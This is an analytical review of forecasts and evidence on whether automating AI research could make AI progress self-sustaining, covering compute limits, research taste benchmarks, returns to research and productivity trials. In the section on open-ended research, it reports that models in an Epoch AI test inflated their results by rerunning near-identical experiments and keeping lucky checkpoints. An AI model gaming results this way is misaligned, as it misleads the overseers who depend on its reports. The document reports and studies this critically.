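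Extra compute may also have made past algorithms look better than they would have with a fixed supply of chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. But some improvements, such as the transformer design used in today's language models, help more in larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated that it was 91 times as efficient at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. A company that had discovered the transformer but couldn't build larger models would have gained much less from it.

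Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but thinks its effect is small. In his invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, it might find that the old ones needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. Only this smaller gain would be available with fixed compute. Davidson guesses that companies make this comparison every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so the two figures should be close. If so, scale dependence only slightly lowers r, the measure of research returns that determines whether feedback can sustain itself. Outsiders can't check this guess without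 company data, which Davidson asks companies to publish.

Scale dependence also makes it riskier to rely on small experiments, one of Davidson's ways around the limit. An idea that saves 10% of compute in a small model and 75% in a large one is easy to dismiss after a small test. Testing at several small sizes would help, since the transformer's advantage was already growing between 10^15 and 10^17 operations. But the extra tests use more compute, and they work only if the trend continues at larger sizes.

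### How soon extra coding stops helping

The tighter the limit on compute, the less it matters whether an AI is a very good coder or a superhuman one. The table below uses the same assumptions as before, with compute fixed and equal weight on both inputs.

| ρ | Speed-up from raising labour from 10 to 100 times today's | Labour needed for fivefold software progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.09 | impossible |
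| −0.4 | 1.6 | 1,700 times today's |
| −0.2 | 2.2 | 54 times |
| 0 | 3.2 | 25 times |

In the top row, a company with ten times today's research labour is already within 9% of the research speed of one with a hundred times as much. Superhuman coding would then be only a marker, because most of the benefit would have come earlier. In the bottom row, the company with more labour is more than three times as fast, so a sudden increase in labour would clearly speed up research. But the formula itself has no jumps, so any jump in research speed would have to come from a jump in labour or from a company suddenly reorganising its work.

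Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder is hard to reconcile with a ρ of −0.4, unless compute has a much smaller weight than labour. It fits better with Greenblatt's rule, under which a fivefold speed-up requires a labour uplift of about 19-fold. The polls and rules of thumb mostly favour this view that compute limits progress less, but they concern uplifts of up to about 30-fold. The curves differ most at uplifts of 100-fold and beyond, where nobody has data.

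An SC might also multiply only the coding, whereas L in the formula stands for all research labour, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A company would then have far more working code than it had the compute to run, so it would gain most from knowing which experiments to run.

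## Research judgement after coding is automated

Once AI does all of a company's coding, people still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. The sooner AI can match them at this, the more the coding milestone matters. If the first superhuman coder (SC) could also choose experiments as well as the best researchers, it would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the company would no longer need human researchers. If AI took another ten years to choose experiments well, superhuman coding would bring one speed-up, and further gains would depend on how well people chose them.

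Better choices also ease the shortage of chips. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as a colleague does from two effectively has twice the experiment compute. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weight on labour and compute, unlimited coding labour could make software progress at most 5.7 times as fast. Doubling what the company learns from each experiment would raise that limit to 11.3 times.

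### Four ways from coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gap by imagining that people had to turn an SC into an SAR without AI help or more hardware. The chances and human-only times below are theirs. The last three columns show how long the same work would take with AI help of different strengths.

| What an SC still needs to become an SAR | Chance | People alone (80% range) | AI doubles the pace | AI makes it 5 times as fast | AI's help grows from 5 to 25 times |
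|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New training environments, at no greater compute cost | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| New training environments, at greater compute cost | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| The solution to a scientific problem | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |

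One argument against a gap between automating coding and automating research judgement is that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Another is that great engineers and great scientists may share the same general habits, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know and understand. An AI with those habits might then need little else.

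An SC might instead lack skills that its training didn't cover. The company would then build new training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way to score the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested asking the AI to replicate a paper, to predict an experiment's result before running it, or to work out from six-month-old data which lines of research had since succeeded. If such training used no more compute than the SC's did, the main delay would be the time engineers needed to design and test it. But the AI might have to practise on large projects, with teams of agents doing the equivalent of years of work. The company would then also have to wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute required.

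Scoring these tasks is hard, and Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that this could be a serious obstacle. They pointed out that parts of coding have the same problem, since no automatic test shows whether a program does what the scientist in charge intended. Whatever solved the problem for the SC might therefore work for these tasks too. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives an idea of the progress on scoring so far. It used an AI judge with a marking scheme to score attempts at replication. When this judge disagreed with a simpler one, human experts preferred the marking-scheme judge's score 63% of the time, which could still be chance.

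In the last case, the SC's design prevents it from doing something research requires, perhaps learning from very few examples or without a clear signal of success. Better practice tasks would not fix this, so someone would have to invent a new method. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would take people years but not decades, because AI researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the previous ten years.

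When their simulation accounted for AI help with the research, the median time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher was 0.3 years (about four months), with a 10% chance that it would take more than about 11 months. Four forecasters working with FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years (about seven months).

The simulation applies the same speed-up to every case, which probably makes the hard cases look too easy. An SC would help most with building training environments, which is largely engineering, and least with finding a missing scientific idea. The twofold column may therefore be the better guide for the missing-idea row, and it gives 30 months. The odds also assume that an SC arrives by March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that most obstacles that would prevent an SAR in 2027 would also have prevented an SC, so someone who expects superhuman coding to arrive later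 has less reason to accept these odds.

### Taste as a quantity

The potential gain from better judgement depends on how much researchers differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if all staff were as good as the company's best person rather than its median one. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25 in that speedup.

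If that is right, an SC with ordinary research taste would miss a large possible gain. But eight friends of the forecasters are a very small sample, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed only a fourfold gain. They also supposed that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top people at choosing experiments, mainly because they saw no sharp levelling-off among the best human researchers. That is weak evidence about AI so much better than those researchers.

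In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, AI always has some level of research taste, which rises as AI improves, rather than falling into one of a list of cases. The model measures taste by how much value the AI gets from each experiment. An automated coder (AC) arrives with whatever taste AI has by then. The time from there to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on that starting level, how quickly taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research in the meantime. The AI's suggestions improve both before and after coding is fully automated, with no jump at that point, until they are as good as those of the best person on the staff.

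The smooth curve for improvement in research taste is an assumption, and for most of the model's first year its slope was a guess too. A scientific barrier doesn't fit that curve well, because taste could stop improving until somebody found a way past the barrier.

### Choosing experiments with a score to aim at

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures AI's skill at choosing experiments separately from its skill at coding. The model under test reads a research problem and describes an experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing training data and pre-training language models, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts, who used the same coding AI but made their decisions without AI help. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

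The main measure compares how much compute a model and an expert need to reach the same result. A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 scores 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The leading models' scores had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 they have doubled every 3.0 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn used this rate instead of Kokotajlo's in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research taste alone could drive ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%.

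Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring how much compute each attempt needed. By this measure, models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. Measured taste can accelerate while quality improves steadily because results improve slowly towards the end of a project. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that reaches 90% after 40 hours has taken twice as long as the expert, so it scores 0.5 for taste. A model that matches the expert's final score in 40 hours scores 1, so an 11% better result doubles the measure of taste.

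Both scales are valid. A company short of chips cares about saving compute, while one that wants the best possible model may care more about the final result. But the three-month doubling doesn't show that AI's judgement has suddenly begun to improve faster.

Some parts of that judgement are improving slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until 2030. Models are also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

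Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions against the published literature. Every one adjusted or combined existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The same was true of all the human experts' submissions, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from people. Combining known methods may be the sensible approach when working with one chip and a clear target.

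Agents have also beaten experts at other research with clear measures of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents did better than people at optimising small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. When agents can measure success, they can try many methods and keep whichever works, so they may have won partly because they are persistent and engineering takes them little effort.

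### Open-ended research

Agents do much worse when they have to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% if we ignored how much its method slowed down training, but Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work.

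Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that relied on such reports would have to check every one, which would take up the time of people whose judgement is already scarce.

Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still fell short of its result. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. This complicates the view that AI can carry out research and lacks only ideas. The models had the idea but could not get its full benefit, either because they implemented it badly or because they misread early failures.

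Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no target. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate credit for chips to produce a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

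They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Conference reviewing is too erratic for a narrow rejection to mean much, but these were clear rejections. The authors knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. However, a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves, though nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors. Their first hypotheses were close to the ones the human authors had started with. But they responded poorly to disappointing early results. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and wrote papers about what had not worked. One had planned 42 hours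 of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose the right problems and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people pursued. This comparison would also penalise a model for having a better idea than anyone else. But when experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on chance of success, and those unlike any human paper were rated worst.

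In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models only to choose the better of two research proposals. To build the test, they had experienced AI safety researchers rate proposals, discuss their disagreements and rate them again. They kept 92 pairs in which the raters were confident and one proposal was rated clearly higher. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance.

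With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may not be better than the other models. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had done little thinking and no web searches. The right answers are also only opinions, and Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before the discussions. Even so, a model with excellent but unusual judgement should probably do better than chance on the pairs that researchers found easiest.

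### Is judgement behind, or do the tests undersell it?

AI might lag at research judgement because judgement is hard to score. Companies train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and few research tasks are like that. This fits the broad pattern that agents beat experts at well-measured problems but fail at choosing between proposals or writing a paper. METR's finding that models could not design useful AI evaluations fits it too.

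Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a score by hiding the scoring method and results from the models on four of their tasks, while changing little else. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the score. If the drop is real, it is fairly small compared with the trend. If AI's taste doubles every three months, losing half of it would set AI back by three months. The two models also lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that AI improves more slowly without a score.

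Epoch AI's test is harder to explain this way, because the models could measure their success and still failed. The task required a new method, while the best submissions in TasteVal combined existing ones. Models may therefore struggle partly because an answer is far from anything already published. More practice at scored tasks might not fix that, which makes it a little more plausible that the obstacle is an unsolved scientific problem.

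The other explanation is that judgement is already improving along with coding, and these tests were too early or too demanding to show it. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 in TasteVal, while Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 a few months later. A paper good enough for NeurIPS is also a high standard, since much useful work inside a company would never pass as original research. AI companies may not have been training for this skill yet, in which case the recent gains were a by-product of general improvement.

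However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance at choosing between proposals, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. TasteVal gave every model its research problem, so its trend doesn't show whether AI is getting better at deciding which problems are worth solving. *TastyBench* compares choosing a problem to picking which mountain to climb, and choosing an approach to deciding how to climb it. The evidence that AI is catching up is strong only for choosing an approach.

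In the Kirgis experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, a company could train models on the reviewer's verdicts, using them as the score that research otherwise lacks. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. *SoundnessBench* (2026) shows how testing a reviewer only on bad work can mislead. Under standard instructions, an older open model, Llama 3.3, caught only 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. Harsher instructions raised this to 56%, but the model then also rejected a quarter of the sound ones.

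The studies make it unlikely that the first AI to match a company's engineers will also match its best researchers at everything. Agents can already do all the engineering for a small research project and still waste the project. The missing-skills cases fit this best. TasteVal suggests that the gap in choosing experiments on a given problem could close within months of the coding milestone, or even before it. Nobody has yet measured a trend in AI's ability to pick the problem or to know when a failed test should end an idea.

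How much that remaining gap would slow a company down depends on what kind of work produces its progress. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement against a known measure. If most of it is steady improvement, a few people could set the targets and leave the rest to AI, and research could speed up a great deal before any AI qualified as an SAR.

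## When progress becomes self-sustaining

Automating AI research would speed it up, but the speed-up might fade as the easier discoveries ran out. Progress would be self-sustaining only if it kept getting faster with no new chips, and feedback alone doesn't guarantee that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips. Yet steady progress in chipmaking has required ever more research effort, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

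### The loop in numbers

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adapts a standard model of economic growth. In the model, research effort improves software, and better software increases research effort because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. But each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Whether progress becomes self-sustaining depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency has doubled when a company needs half as much computing power for the same capability.

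Suppose r is 1, and people needed 1,000 researcher-years to bring software to its present level. The next doubling takes another 1,000 researcher-years, the one after that 2,000, and the one after that 4,000. With a human staff of constant size, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce. The workforce then grows as fast as the work required, so each doubling takes the same time.

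For other values of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and the workforce is twice as large. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
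| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |

Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above the threshold of 1. Below that, it slows down even though AI does all the research, so I. J. Good was wrong to think that machines designing better machines would be enough for an explosion. Automation still makes progress much faster in the bottom row. With r at 1 and a constant human staff, the same ten doublings would take 85 years.

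This threshold depends on r, the returns to research, rather than on coding skill. A company could go from good AI coders to superhuman ones while r stayed the same. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't look dramatic at first, because the first three doublings take 2.7 months if r is 1.2 and 3.6 months if it is 0.8.

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. Forethought's full model allows for duplicated work and a fixed supply of chips by multiplying the exponent, 1/r − 1, by a number below one. This makes both acceleration and slowdown gentler but leaves the threshold at r = 1.

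### Estimates of r

If software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. If software doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated in its earlier report, r is about 1.6. A doubling time of eight months gives 1.2, and Tadepalli's central estimate of about nine months gives 1.07. If the doubling time is longer than 9.7 months, r is below 1. Nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to be confident about differences this small.

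Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Most estimates use the compute needed to train a model. Tadepalli relies mainly on the compute needed to run one, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips.

Other fields give different answers. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates includes these:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
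| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Language models are the most relevant entry in the table and the only one whose range lies entirely above 1. Forethought's earlier report estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Its later paper widened the range to 0.4–3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that r would be above 1 when AI first automated research.

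Estimates of r based only on staff are probably too high, because companies were also buying far more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count both, and assume that staff, experiment compute and software efficiency all roughly tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. The exact value is a coincidence of round numbers, but it shows how little evidence there is that r is clearly above or below the threshold.

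### When AI automates only coding

The formula assumes that AI does all the research, but a superhuman coder (SC) may do only part of it. Two earlier models allow for partial automation, and neither gives coding a special role. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model runs from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. It also includes chip research and growing spending on compute. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) connects the automation of tasks to investment and economic growth.

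The following table uses Tadepalli's model of research tasks to show the effect of automating coding alone. It assumes that coding is half of research, and that AI does all of the coding while people do the rest. It uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The last column shows roughly how high r must be for the next doubling of software to come as quickly as the previous one.

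| AI coding labour, relative to the human staff | Research effort, relative to people alone | Gain from doubling AI coding labour again | r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 36% | 2.2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11% | 6.4 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 3% | 25 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | none | no value is enough |

Coding alone therefore can't sustain the loop in this model. The feedback through coding also weakens as AI coders become more plentiful, so it is close to its weakest at the SC milestone. Progress after that depends on how quickly AI takes over the other half.

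The loop can sustain itself before AI takes over every task. Tadepalli derives two conditions for this. AI has to become more efficient quickly enough, so that a fixed number of chips can do ever more research, and it has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more work.

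The standard growth model needs only one condition because it treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On the central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work still done by people, so their share might fall from 50% to 20% after one doubling and to 8% after two.

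Both conditions hold on Tadepalli's central estimates, but the efficiency condition holds only narrowly. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop requires at least 2. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, the efficiency condition held in 56% of simulations, the task condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, more than any other input.

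The task condition seems less likely to hold when research judgement is included. Experts in *TASTE* took about ten minutes per proposal to choose the better of two research proposals. Two leading models did little better than chance, even though models with time horizons of many hours already existed. Some tasks that take people little time are evidently very hard for AI. If people still had to do these tasks while AI did the rest, the loop would eventually stop sustaining itself.

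It could still go a long way first. If people had to keep a tenth of the work, the most that research effort could grow would be tenfold if the tasks had to stay in fixed proportions, and about 370-fold with Tadepalli's central value. (Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, which would probably limit research well before the higher figure.)

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Many people call AI's contribution to its own progress recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) points out in a July note that some use the term for any feedback, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote the note, instead ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would speed up even if staff and compute stopped growing.

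Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. One test of whether this loop sustains itself is to multiply the effects of its steps. If the combined effect is more than proportional, progress accelerates. METR is most uncertain about the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They calculate that each one-point gain must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to become self-sustaining. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive.

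To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. They took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported and spread it over the 16 points, which gives about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only 47%, so each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last.

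The true figure for that period was probably even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their uplift, and that a gain in labour raises research output by a smaller proportion because research also needs compute. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a fourfold labour uplift makes research only 2.1 times as fast, or 5% per point. For the loop to sustain itself at 5%, r would have to be about 3.2, at the top of the range for language models.

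But an average over 16 points can hide a rapid recent increase. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the most recent figure would be 19%, well above the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

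The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI might be very good at making the low-level code that runs on chips more efficient, partly because a computer can easily check the result. But if that code already achieves half of the chips' potential, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would then depend on algorithms that are harder to improve. A growth spurt seems a likely effect of superhuman coding in particular.

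An acceleration might also be confined to certain skills. AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms and passing tests without improving much at work that has no clear measure of success. These gains would sustain the loop if research needed only better algorithms.

### Feedback through research taste

In the AI Futures Project's model, self-sustaining feedback comes mainly from research taste. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, which helps build a better AI that chooses still better experiments. This loop doesn't need more chips or more AI researchers, but it sustains itself only if taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find.

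In 38% of the project's simulations, taste alone is enough to make each doubling faster than the last. In the median run, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, about the same as the simple formula gives when r is 0.8. On these numbers, automating coding would most likely produce a burst of progress that gradually slows.

These results depend heavily on how quickly taste improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, TasteVal's faster rate of improvement raised the chance of a self-sustaining taste loop from 51% to 88%. But TasteVal found that rate only for compute saved, not for the quality of results, so the 88% is less reliable than it might seem.

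If the taste loop can sustain itself, it could start doing so soon after AI automates coding, and observers might credit the coding milestone with the resulting acceleration. But a superhuman coder whose taste was not improving would not cause that acceleration.

### How far could it go?

Forethought's later paper estimates how much progress would follow if AI fully automated research while a company's hardware stayed fixed. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took about three years.

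The forecast starts with an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought considers this closer to a superhuman coder than to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because it only matches ordinary researchers' judgement. But an AI can qualify as a superhuman coder with worse judgement than that, so the forecast doesn't automatically apply to superhuman coders.

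The headline forecast depends less on self-sustaining feedback than it seems to. Forethought assumes that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so fitting three years of progress into one using software alone requires software progress to be six times as fast. It estimates that the initial speed-up from automation is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. This initial speed-up alone is more than sixfold in about 60% of cases. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a 20-fold speed-up, which the initial speed-up exceeds in about 17% of cases.

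The forecast would therefore be almost the same if progress jumped once and then continued at a constant rate. In the full simulation, the runs in which progress speeds up and those in which it slows down roughly cancel out. Someone can think r is slightly below 1 and still expect a very fast year, or be sure that r is above 1 and not expect one because they think the initial speed-up will be small.

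Growth also can't continue forever, even if r starts well above 1. Forethought assumes that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. If the first AI to automate research took 10^28 operations to train, a 10,000-fold improvement would make training about as efficient as human learning. The rest of the range is largely a guess about how far AI could surpass people. A figure of 10^26 operations seems more plausible now that most of 2026's Claude models used less than that. In that case, software would start a hundred times closer to the same limits.

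In Forethought's model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings on the way to the limit. Progress would be fastest at that point, which comes after a tenfold improvement if the limit is a million-fold, or after about 460-fold if the limit is 10^16. Progress would stay fast for some time afterward but would no longer accelerate.

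### Adding more chips

Companies will probably keep buying chips when their AI becomes able to do research. More chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, so software progress could continue to accelerate even if r is somewhat below 1.

AI can also help supply the chips, by designing better ones or speeding up their production. In a separate analysis, Forethought put the chance that software feedback alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for feedback through better chip technology and 80% for feedback through chip production. The two chip loops would probably take longer to start because they need new equipment and factories. They therefore matter less for whether progress takes off within months of a coding milestone than for whether it keeps accelerating over the following years.

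The loops can also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields whose discoveries help each other, while a growing economy pays for more research in all of them. In one simple simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth would hit physical limits first. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, which goes well beyond automating coding.

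Politics could slow the chip loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Erdil's doubts

Ege Erdil helped run Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He has long doubted that software feedback could go very far, and in 2025 he and Matthew Barnett were sceptical that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms by more than about tenfold. Forethought expects an improvement of at least several factors of ten.

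One reason for doubt is that r may be too low. Erdil helped produce the chess estimate of 0.83, which would make each doubling take about 15% longer than the last. But the estimate's range extends to 1.12, and progress in chess programs may be a poor guide to progress in language models.

A shortage of experiment compute is a more serious problem for the loop. Forethought's model allows for fixed chips, but it assumes that doubling AI labour always raises research effort by the same percentage. If labour is a poor substitute for chips, that percentage falls with each doubling. A company with ten times today's research labour would raise its research effort by only 20% if it doubled that labour, assuming equal weight on labour and compute and the value of ρ that Epoch AI took from factories, −0.4. The loop would then sustain itself only if r were at least about 3.9, which is near or above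 the top of every published range.

Forethought's reasons for doubting the factory figure, such as the many ways to get more from each experiment, therefore matter a great deal. METR's July note reviews possible bottlenecks in compute, data and AI's range of skills, and finds overwhelming evidence for none of them. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough. But extra researchers, human or AI, still need chips to test their ideas.

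Erdil is now less sceptical than these arguments might suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both considered this difference fairly small and thought that even the lower estimate justified serious planning.

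Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expected AI that could beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu opened with a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil's expectations have probably also moved earlier.

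Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that AI's lack of basic learning abilities limits its productivity at work. If those abilities matter as much for AI research as for other jobs, automating coding will leave an important part of the self-improvement loop missing. If AI can improve algorithms without them, the loop could start while AI still can't reliably replace many office workers.

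## What has been measured inside AI companies

If AI speeds up research gradually, AI companies should have been getting faster well before AI could do all of their coding. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for missing this possibility and concentrating on full automation. Six months later, METR concluded that research at Anthropic had sped up, although the earliest careful measurements had suggested the opposite.

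### Trials with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects and recorded how long each one took. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. It found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

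The tools in that trial are long out of date, and the developers were maintaining software they knew well rather than doing AI research. The result is still a reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither estimate rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

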